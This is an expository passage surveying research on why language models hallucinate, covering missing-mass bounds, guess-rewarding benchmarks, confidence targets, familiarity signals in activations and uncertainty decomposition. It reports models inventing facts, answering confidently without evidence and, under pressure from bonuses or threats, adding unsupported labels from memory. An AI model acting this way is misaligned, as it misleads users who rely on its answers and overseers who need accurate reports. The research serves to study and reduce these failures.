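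In this formula, calibration means how closely the model's output matches its training source. It is measured by δ, the difference between the share of the model's generated texts that have a probability above the threshold and the same share for texts from the training source. A model can have a small δ even if its stated confidence in its answers is badly off.

A model that responds "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it produces that response far more often than the source does. Its δ is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Pretraining discourages this behavior because it tends to shrink δ. Whenever δ is above zero, the model would fit the corpus better if the probabilities of all above-threshold texts were multiplied by some constant and the total rescaled to 1.

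So these errors are inevitable only for a model that imitates its source. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make them. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the errors to zero.

### Estimating how much the corpus lacks

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training corpus. How often it errs depends on how often such birthdays come up. Nobody can count them by searching the corpus, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate their share, called the missing mass. This is the probability that the next item drawn from a source does not appear in the sample so far. Turing's estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

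Suppose a sample has ten statements about birthdays. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are about three different people. The estimated missing mass, which is the probability that a new statement is about someone not in the sample, is 3/10. To see why, suppose we remove one of the ten statements at random. The probability that none of the other nine mentions the same person is 3/10, because this happens only if we removed one of the three single statements. An estimate from ten statements is very rough, but an estimate from 100 million is within about 0.06 percentage points of the truth with 99% probability.

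Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to training. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Examples in which the source itself gives "I don't know" do not count as answers. They assume that every question has one correct answer, that chance picks this answer from a list of possible ones, and that no answer gives a clue to any other. Then their Theorem 2 holds for any training method, with at least 99% probability:

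error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ.

Take a corpus with 100 million examples about birthdays, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday it gives only once.

- The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.20.
- Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055.
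- The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42 and the square root is 10,000, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146.

The error rate is therefore at least 0.18 − δ. A pretrained model with δ near zero would give a wrong birthday in at least about 18% of its responses. The third term lowers the bound considerably in smaller corpora, to about 0.077 with one million examples and below zero with 10,000.

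The theorem also gives an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a method with a δ of zero whose error rate in this example is at most about 20.1%. It memorises every answer in the corpus. For people the corpus doesn't cover, it responds "I don't know" as often as the source would, and otherwise picks a date at random.

This method gives the correct birthday for all 20 million people who appear once. It errs on people whose birthdays are not in the corpus, and the people who appear once are used only to estimate how often the others come up. Real models can also fail to learn a fact that appears once in the corpus, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

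Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between singletons and hallucinations. They also give cases at the edges of the theory. Most national capitals appear in a corpus many times, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and papers also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' pages, CVs and reading lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

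### What missing mass leaves out

The theorem does not fit the velarin question well. "Does velarin raise blood pressure in pregnancy?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the bound is far below zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it does not allow "I don't know" as a valid response. The effects of related drugs also offer some clue to the answer, so it is not arbitrary.

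They also assume that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training examples. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems right, since people have less reason to ask about Einstein's birthday than about things that few texts mention.

A deeper limit is that missing mass excludes questions nobody has answered. Kalai and colleagues define it as the probability that the next example from the source answers a question that the corpus does not. A birthday missing from the corpus may well be in an obituary that the developers did not collect, in which case drawing more text from the same source would eventually supply it. But if nobody has run a trial of velarin in pregnancy, no amount of further text would supply one, because the source either never raises the question or reports only that nobody knows.

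A corpus can therefore have almost no missing mass and still have no evidence on nearly all possible questions. Suppose there are 1,000 drugs and 100 side effects, which make 100,000 possible pairs. Medical authors write about only 1,000 of these pairs, and the corpus covers each of those at least 100 times. No pair occurs just once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, and the next paper will almost certainly concern a pair the corpus already covers. But the corpus has no text on the other 99,000 pairs.

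Missing mass thus measures the gaps left by collecting too little of what people wrote, but not those left because nobody did a study. The theorem still helps explain the behavior, because nothing in pretraining would make a model treat the two kinds of gap differently. Texts that name a drug and a side effect usually go on to report a finding, so a model that imitates them will tend to report one for velarin too.

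### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could change this, since developers can reward a model for abstaining. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses at random, with a 1/365 chance of being right each time, will score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that abstains will score zero.

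"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests that feature on popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors, so an invented answer can outscore an honest "I don't know". Developers use scores on such tests to choose training data, methods and which version of a model to release.

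Comparing models by accuracy alone can greatly distort the result. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly, answered 76.8% wrongly and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, answered 20.8% wrongly and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini was the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

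When instructed to always make a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini reached with the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The question sets a confidence target t, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the probability of being right is q, the expected score of an answer is

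q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if q = 60% | If q = 80% | If q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%; the *Nature* version has 3.

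Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the confidence target and the penalty, since a model can't adjust to a penalty that the prompt doesn't mention. They also propose changing the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

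The *Nature* version tests this on four models, using a simple method of reducing errors. Each model answers every question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | With the agreement check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
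| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check improved scores even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model could take the penalty into account. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

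Others have adopted some parts of the proposal. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score like that of *AA-Omniscience*. This score amounts to a fixed confidence target of 50%, which is far too low for a question about taking a drug during pregnancy.

Researchers have also used stated targets in training. An early attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because their model behaved the same way whatever target the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, which samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0 at a target of 0.5, and −9, −9, 0 and 0 at a target of 0.9. After both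 steps, each group becomes −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the difference between the targets is lost.

He and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets as training went on, so that the largest penalties would not outweigh the rest. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and on 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it clearly responded to the target but still fell short of 90%.

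The method did worst where models lack knowledge. On grade-school mathematics, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model met every accuracy target. On a version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. That implies that roughly 9% of its answers were right, barely more than the 8% it got right when it had to answer everything. It lost fewer points than a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so abstaining helped. But it was poor at separating right from wrong among the answers it still gave. He and colleagues observe that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves little basis for estimating confidence.

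Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Users rarely state a confidence target, and the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" exclude hedged answers such as "I would guess". A single penalty also doesn't reflect that some errors do more harm than others.

Better penalties would discourage answers that are unlikely to be right, but not the many that are probably right despite a lack of direct evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 untested drugs, answering "no" each time was right 95% of the time. Even with a target of 0.9, that answer has an expected score of +0.5, so the model would earn points without indicating that no study exists. Questions that nobody has studied also have no answer key, so tests rarely include them unless the designers look for them, as AbstentionBench's designers did.

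### Hedging as a habit of writing

Even with the right rewards, a model has to learn to connect a gap in its knowledge with words such as "I don't know", and pretraining does little to teach this. People who have nothing to say about a question usually write nothing. People who write that something "remains unknown" tend to know the subject well enough to see the gap, so the phrase occurs mostly in texts on topics that other texts also cover. Adding more such phrases to the corpus would not be enough, because the bound in Theorem 2 holds however often the source responds "I don't know".

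Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied what a model learns about hedging from text alone. They trained a small model (318 million parameters) only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The corpus had 1.56 billion tokens, and the researchers removed all English letters and Arabic numerals from it. They did no post-training, so nobody had rewarded the model for admitting or hiding ignorance.

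They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 31 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally probable tokens. The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real events, such as a general's march from Longxi, and 92 about fabricated ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab empire. Another 92 added an invention to a real event. In one, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flight. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the fabricated ones (2.39 times as high) and 132.8 for the mixed ones.

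The full prompts about real events occurred at most once in the corpus, so the model had not simply memorised them. But parts of them were common. The phrase about the general's march occurred 40 times and the one about conquering the Arabs never did, so some of the difference may come from familiar wording rather than knowledge of history.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 to 50 times and counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard". These phrases appeared in 8.3% of answers to questions on topics inside the corpus, but in only 3.5% of answers to questions outside it. Chen and colleagues trace this to a polite convention in the old texts, in which an official begins with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed and confident answer. The model reproduced the formula in settings that resembled the originals. When asked about the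 internet, which none of its texts mention, it had no such formula to reproduce and wrote fluent prose about manufacturing in the style of a Qing dynasty decree.

The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% has a p-value of 0.023, but it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent of each other. Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. The sturdier finding is that hedging did not increase for unfamiliar questions, either during training or in seven older English and Japanese models. Five of the eight models give the range:

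| Model | Perplexity, fabricated ÷ real | Hedging inside the corpus | Hedging outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318 million parameters | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small (English), 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (English), 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small (Japanese), 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna 1B (Japanese), 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

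Only GPT-2 XL hedged noticeably more outside its corpus, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia and general web text, hardly hedged at all.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to express ignorance does not emerge from pretraining. The evidence supports this for models of the size they tested, but the largest had 1.56 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The tests of hedging were also small, with 30 questions for the English models and 10 for the Japanese ones, and counting set phrases misses doubt expressed in other words. The perplexity results suggest that these models carry some signal of familiarity that pretraining does not connect to their choice of words. The next section discusses this signal.

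Larger corpora have their own conventions. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages and words such as "probably" or "certainly" in several kinds of text. "100%" is very common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who say they are certain. "50%" is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. A model trained on this mixture may produce "50%" or "100%" because of the kind of text it is imitating.

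Post-training data tend to express certainty more than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets of model conversations. In three of them, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it, though in most of the datasets the largest group was neutral or ambiguous. They also cite work by Zhou and colleagues on reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. These models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Human raters had apparently preferred answers without doubt, and training passed that preference on.

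To see whether such habits carry over into models' answers, Ulmer and colleagues compared how often each expression occurs in the texts with how often six commercial models used it. The two frequency rankings agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence is indirect because the developers do not disclose their corpora, so outsiders cannot check whether these texts are in them.

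The same six older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also answered 250 quiz questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most of them expressed uncertainty either in words or in percentages, or not at all. When they played citizens addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and percentages. The questions were the same in both settings, so the increase came from the listener's rank.

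## Can a model detect that it never learned something?

The Classical Chinese model gave invented events lower probabilities than real ones, so its computations contained some information about what was in its training data. To abstain when it should, a model needs this information before it starts to answer, and the information has to affect which words it produces. Researchers have looked for both the information and its effect on the output by examining models' internal activations as they process a name.

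### Directions for known and unknown names

A model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of numbers called activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond to directions in that space. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to express each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set, which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. Steering means adding a multiple α of one direction while the model runs, to see how the output changes:

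new activations = old activations + α × direction

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied both methods to Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each direction by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names. The highest scores were in the middle layers, and the best directions worked for all four kinds of name. One direction that marks unknown names was active on the song title "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

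The researchers then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whereas the unsteered model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

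Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the version of Gemma without post-training, yet the same directions control refusals in the chat version. So pretraining seems to produce the familiarity signal, and post-training seems to connect it to refusals. This would explain why Chen and colleagues, whose Classical Chinese model had no post-training, found a trace of familiarity but no matching increase in hedging.

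The unknown names came from Wikidata, a public database, so texts about them probably exist, and some may be in Gemma's corpus. The signal indicates that Gemma failed to recall facts, whatever the cause.

### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model say it lacks enough information is active by default. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature activates and suppresses this response. The unknown name Michael Batkin does not have this effect, so the model declines to answer. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model claim, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

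The mechanism can also fail on its own. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the familiarity feature may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up an answer.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The steering results are good evidence about the examples, but they don't show how often misfires happen in ordinary use.

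### Reading familiarity before the answer

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran a larger test of how well familiarity can be read from a model before it writes anything. The test used four Polish models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), it included 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones, and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. Brzezinka asked each model questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence" and recorded the activations at the question's last token.

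The idea was that recalling a known person should concentrate activity in fewer neurons than making one up. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in a layer, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

The effective number of active neurons is 1 divided by the concentration. For four neurons with activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the values of pᵢ are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the concentration is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2. Four equal activations give a concentration of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. A second measure used the entropy of the same values. Neither measure needs training on labelled examples.

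The table gives scores for the better of the two measures on athletes. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the measure correctly orders a random pair of names, one from each group, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column counts the famous athletes for whom all five of the model's answers were correct.

| Bielik model | Famous or invented | Famous or obscure | Obscure or invented | Always correct, of 42 famous |
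|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 |

Even the smallest model's activations separate famous names from the rest almost perfectly. The other three categories gave similar results, and a classifier trained on one category usually worked on the others. Separating obscure athletes from invented ones is much harder. A trained classifier reached 0.82 to 0.91, so the model's activations do differ between the two groups, but the signal is far weaker than the one for fame. Brzezinka picked the best layer for each score, and with randomly shuffled labels this selection alone reached about 0.70 in one run out of twenty. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the spelling of the invented names. *PhantomBench* (2026) also found that models behave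 much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare real ones.

This is a serious limit for medical questions. An obscure athlete is like a published trial that the model did not learn, and an invented athlete is like a trial that nobody ran. A literature search could find the published trial, but the familiarity signal would be low in both cases. Brzezinka therefore suggests using the signal to send unfamiliar questions to a search or to trigger abstention, but not to decide whether something exists.

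Familiarity is also a poor guide to accuracy. The smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, but it did not give consistently correct answers about any of the famous ones. Under more lenient grading, which allowed for omissions and cut-off answers, it did so for 6, and the largest model did so for 33. One error credited the footballer Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Among famous athletes, no internal measure reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, though comparing the meanings of several answers predicted errors better across all 126 athletes.

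The Bielik models hardly used the signal. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same questions and refused far more often. It refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka concludes that the Bielik models' failure to refuse comes from how their developers tuned them.

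### Recognition in current models

Outsiders can't read the activations of commercial models, but they can test whether a model recognises a name. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) did this in October 2026 with the names of 995 public figures and synthetic names matched to them by region and gender. They told the models not to guess.

| Model | Public figures recognised | Synthetic names "recognised" |
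|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |

Some of the synthetic names may belong to real people, because Wang and Song removed only those shared with fairly prominent people. Even so, a model's answers about which names it recognises are unreliable if it answers "yes" for up to a fifth of these names.

Wang and Song also asked the models to label a person's occupation, age group and country using only a short text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no clue. When a text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and has a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment. Across texts about public figures that gave no clue, it filled in the occupation from memory in 17.0% of cases, the age group in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did this for synthetic names, and the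 other two models never did it at all.

Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna added in this way, 354 were true of the famous person, so nearly all of them would pass a fact-check even though the text supported none. When a text contradicted what the models had learned, no model answered from memory. Offering a bonus for definite answers raised the rate at which Luna added unsupported occupations from 17.0% to 29.3%, and threatening to remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 25.7%. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name reduced it to zero.

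A trial report that does not mention pregnancy leaves a similar gap. Two of the three models left such gaps open when the instructions allowed it. This is encouraging, but the gaps concerned facts that the models had already learned elsewhere. A model has no fact to recall about an untested drug and would have to infer an answer from general patterns. The gender results are closer to that situation. Despite the same instruction, all three models inferred a person's gender from the name alone in about 7% to 32% of texts.

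### Does frequency in the corpus predict knowledge?

If familiarity comes from repetition, counting how often the corpus mentions something might be simpler. When the corpus is closed, outsiders have to estimate exposure indirectly. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats characters from well-known fiction as familiar and newly constructed names as unfamiliar. Researchers who want counts use models with open corpora or train their own.

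In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled mentions of people, places and things throughout the corpus, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer was the best predictor of a correct answer, better than the number that mention either one or the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when subject and answer often occurred together, but only 7.4% overall.

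However, frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns a fact. The models learned some facts during training intervals with ten or fewer relevant passages and forgot others during intervals with more than a thousand. They also did better on very frequent facts when the passages gave both names instead of using pronouns or descriptions.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight smaller models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contain both parts of a fact. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right about 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% of the more frequent ones. The researchers also fitted a curve for the probability of a right answer after x sentences:

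P(right) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Their most efficient model had an α of 0.12, so the curve gives an accuracy of 12% for a fact with no such sentence, 19% after one sentence, 34% after ten and 49% after 100. The fit is rough and clearly understates accuracy on the most frequent facts.

The 12% means that a model can be right about two things that no counted sentence mentions together. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple counting method missed some relevant sentences and that the models made educated guesses from related facts. Guessing at random among the answer options would also produce some correct answers. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the corpus contained the fact.

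Counting how often a question's words appear in the training corpus works even less well. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short token sequences from each question appeared in the RedPajama models' 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. On general-knowledge questions, the counts predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor, and combining it with the counts improved the results modestly.

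Even ordinary phrases are often missing from the corpus. In one set of general-knowledge questions, 21.1% of four-token sequences and 44.4% of five-token sequences never occurred in it. One missing phrase was "asked king to send him". Models routinely process word sequences that were not in their training data, so a missing phrase is weak evidence that the corpus has no information on a topic. Related words can also appear together without providing relevant evidence. For example, a line that lists pregnancy among the exclusion criteria of a velarin trial mentions both the drug and the condition but gives no evidence about harm.

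### A famous drug and an untested use

The hardest case for a familiarity signal is a question whose parts are all familiar. Suppose velarin has become as famous as aspirin, and someone asks whether it helps psoriasis, a common skin disease with a large literature. Nobody has studied velarin as a treatment for psoriasis, and no text in the corpus mentions both.

Two famous drugs and two well-known diseases form four drug-disease pairs. If scientists have studied only three of those pairs, a rule based only on how familiar each name is would treat all four alike, because all the names are familiar.

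In a model built like Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiarity might make the error more likely. "Velarin" and "psoriasis" could both activate the features for known entities, which would suppress the default refusal, just as a recognised name can when the model knows nothing else about the person. The model might then answer confidently about an untested use of a famous drug but abstain on an obscure one, because an obscure name would be more likely to leave the refusal in place.

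The model would also have plenty of material for an answer, since the corpus describes how velarin works and what drives psoriasis. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives some reason to think that the kind of relation in the question also matters. It covers 15 kinds of relation and uses artificial subjects, so a model should always refuse to answer. Models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, meaning roughly that one fixed formula converts the model's representation of a subject into that of the answer. The paper attributes this to the formula making a plausible answer easy to produce even when the particular fact is missing. The relation between a drug and the diseases it treats may or may not be linear in this sense.

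Models' errors may come from learned associations rather than from fame itself. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with a right and a wrong candidate. If models preferred famous names, they would make more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% for one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% for one Claude setting. The paper attributes the errors to associations, such as those between people and their fields or awards, that override the decisive detail in the question. By analogy, what the corpus links to velarin would matter more than how often it mentions the drug. If many papers describe velarin as reducing inflammation, a model might answer that it helps psoriasis without indicating that this evidence is only indirect.

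A model may also have some information about the pair itself. Gottesman and colleagues' results suggest that models learn something from two names occurring together that they don't learn from each name separately. The Classical Chinese model's high perplexity on real events with invented details may be further evidence of this, although such details could be absurd in a way that an untested use of a drug is not.

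None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can detect that its corpus lacks text about a combination of familiar subjects. The Bielik questions each contain a single name, the questions for the Wikipedia models had known answers, and the artificial subjects in the study of linearity were unfamiliar by design. With an open corpus, researchers could test this directly. They could choose pairs of frequently mentioned drugs and diseases, remove every text that mentions both the drug and the disease for half the pairs, and train a model on the rest. They could then check whether the model's activations or refusals distinguish the removed pairs from the others. A positive result would mean that the model can detect that text about a combination is missing, but not why.

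## Can models tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence?

Even a model that could detect a gap in its corpus would also need to tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence. It may be unsure about velarin because its corpus contains nothing on the question or because it contains ten papers on each side, and a useful answer would differ between the two cases. Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric (from variation in the thing itself) and epistemic (from lack of knowledge). If conflicting evidence produced only aleatoric uncertainty and missing evidence only epistemic, measuring the two would show which case a model was in.

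### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The standard way to measure them uses entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let Y be whether velarin stops the next patient's migraine, and θ the share of patients for whom it works. If we have a probability distribution over θ, the total uncertainty about Y splits exactly into two terms:

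H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The expected entropy, E[H(Y | θ)], is the average of H(θ) over the values θ might have. This uncertainty would remain even if we knew θ, so it counts as aleatoric. The mutual information, I(Y; θ), is how much learning θ would reduce our uncertainty about Y on average, and it counts as epistemic.

If we know θ is 0.5, the next patient's outcome is like a coin toss, with 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. If we know nothing and treat every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the total is still 1 bit, because the average θ is 0.5. The aleatoric part is now the average of H(θ) over that range, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, and the remaining 0.28 bits are epistemic.

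| What we know about θ | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Velarin worked for 50 of 100 patients | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The split does distinguish an untested drug from one with mixed results in 100 patients, which a bare "50%" does not. The difficulty is in the last row, where two laboratory studies disagree, one implying that velarin works for everyone and the other that it works for no one. We would know much more than in complete ignorance, yet the epistemic uncertainty is more than three times as high. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude from this case that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. Conflicting evidence scores 0.01 when the patients'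 results conflict and 1 when the studies do, while missing evidence scores 0.28, so no cut-off on this scale would separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

The variance of θ has the same flaw. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the uniform distribution does not have the highest variance.

The aleatoric figure for an untested drug is also misleading. The true value could be anything from 0 (velarin works for everyone or for no one) to 1 (it works for exactly half), and 0.72 is only an average over these possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained image classifiers on 1% to 100% of the available pictures. Aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on how much data a model has seen, but in three of four cases the estimates started high and fell as the researchers added data.

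Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the all-or-nothing case to show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. In this case it is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among plausible models, but almost zero if defined by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Other researchers measure how far a question lies from the training data. This definition comes closest to corpus silence, and its result would depend on how much data there was nearby. In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. *Position* cites tests by Mucsányi and others in which the rank correlation between the two was 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods.

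### Why trials disagree

Better formulas would not solve the whole problem, because conflict among studies can have aleatoric or epistemic causes. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) lists contradictions in the training data as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. That classification is right if patients respond differently for reasons nobody can measure.

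But suppose that ten velarin trials used a high dose and all found harm, while ten used a low dose and found none. Someone who hasn't noticed the doses would see the next trial's result as a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Sorting the trials by dose removes that uncertainty. The results did vary, but the uncertainty came from not knowing why. Alternatively, the ten trials that found no harm may have stopped measuring blood pressure too early. The conflict would then come from bias, and better trials would remove it.

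*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty the available experiments can reduce. The paper uses a coin toss to explain why. A toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance.

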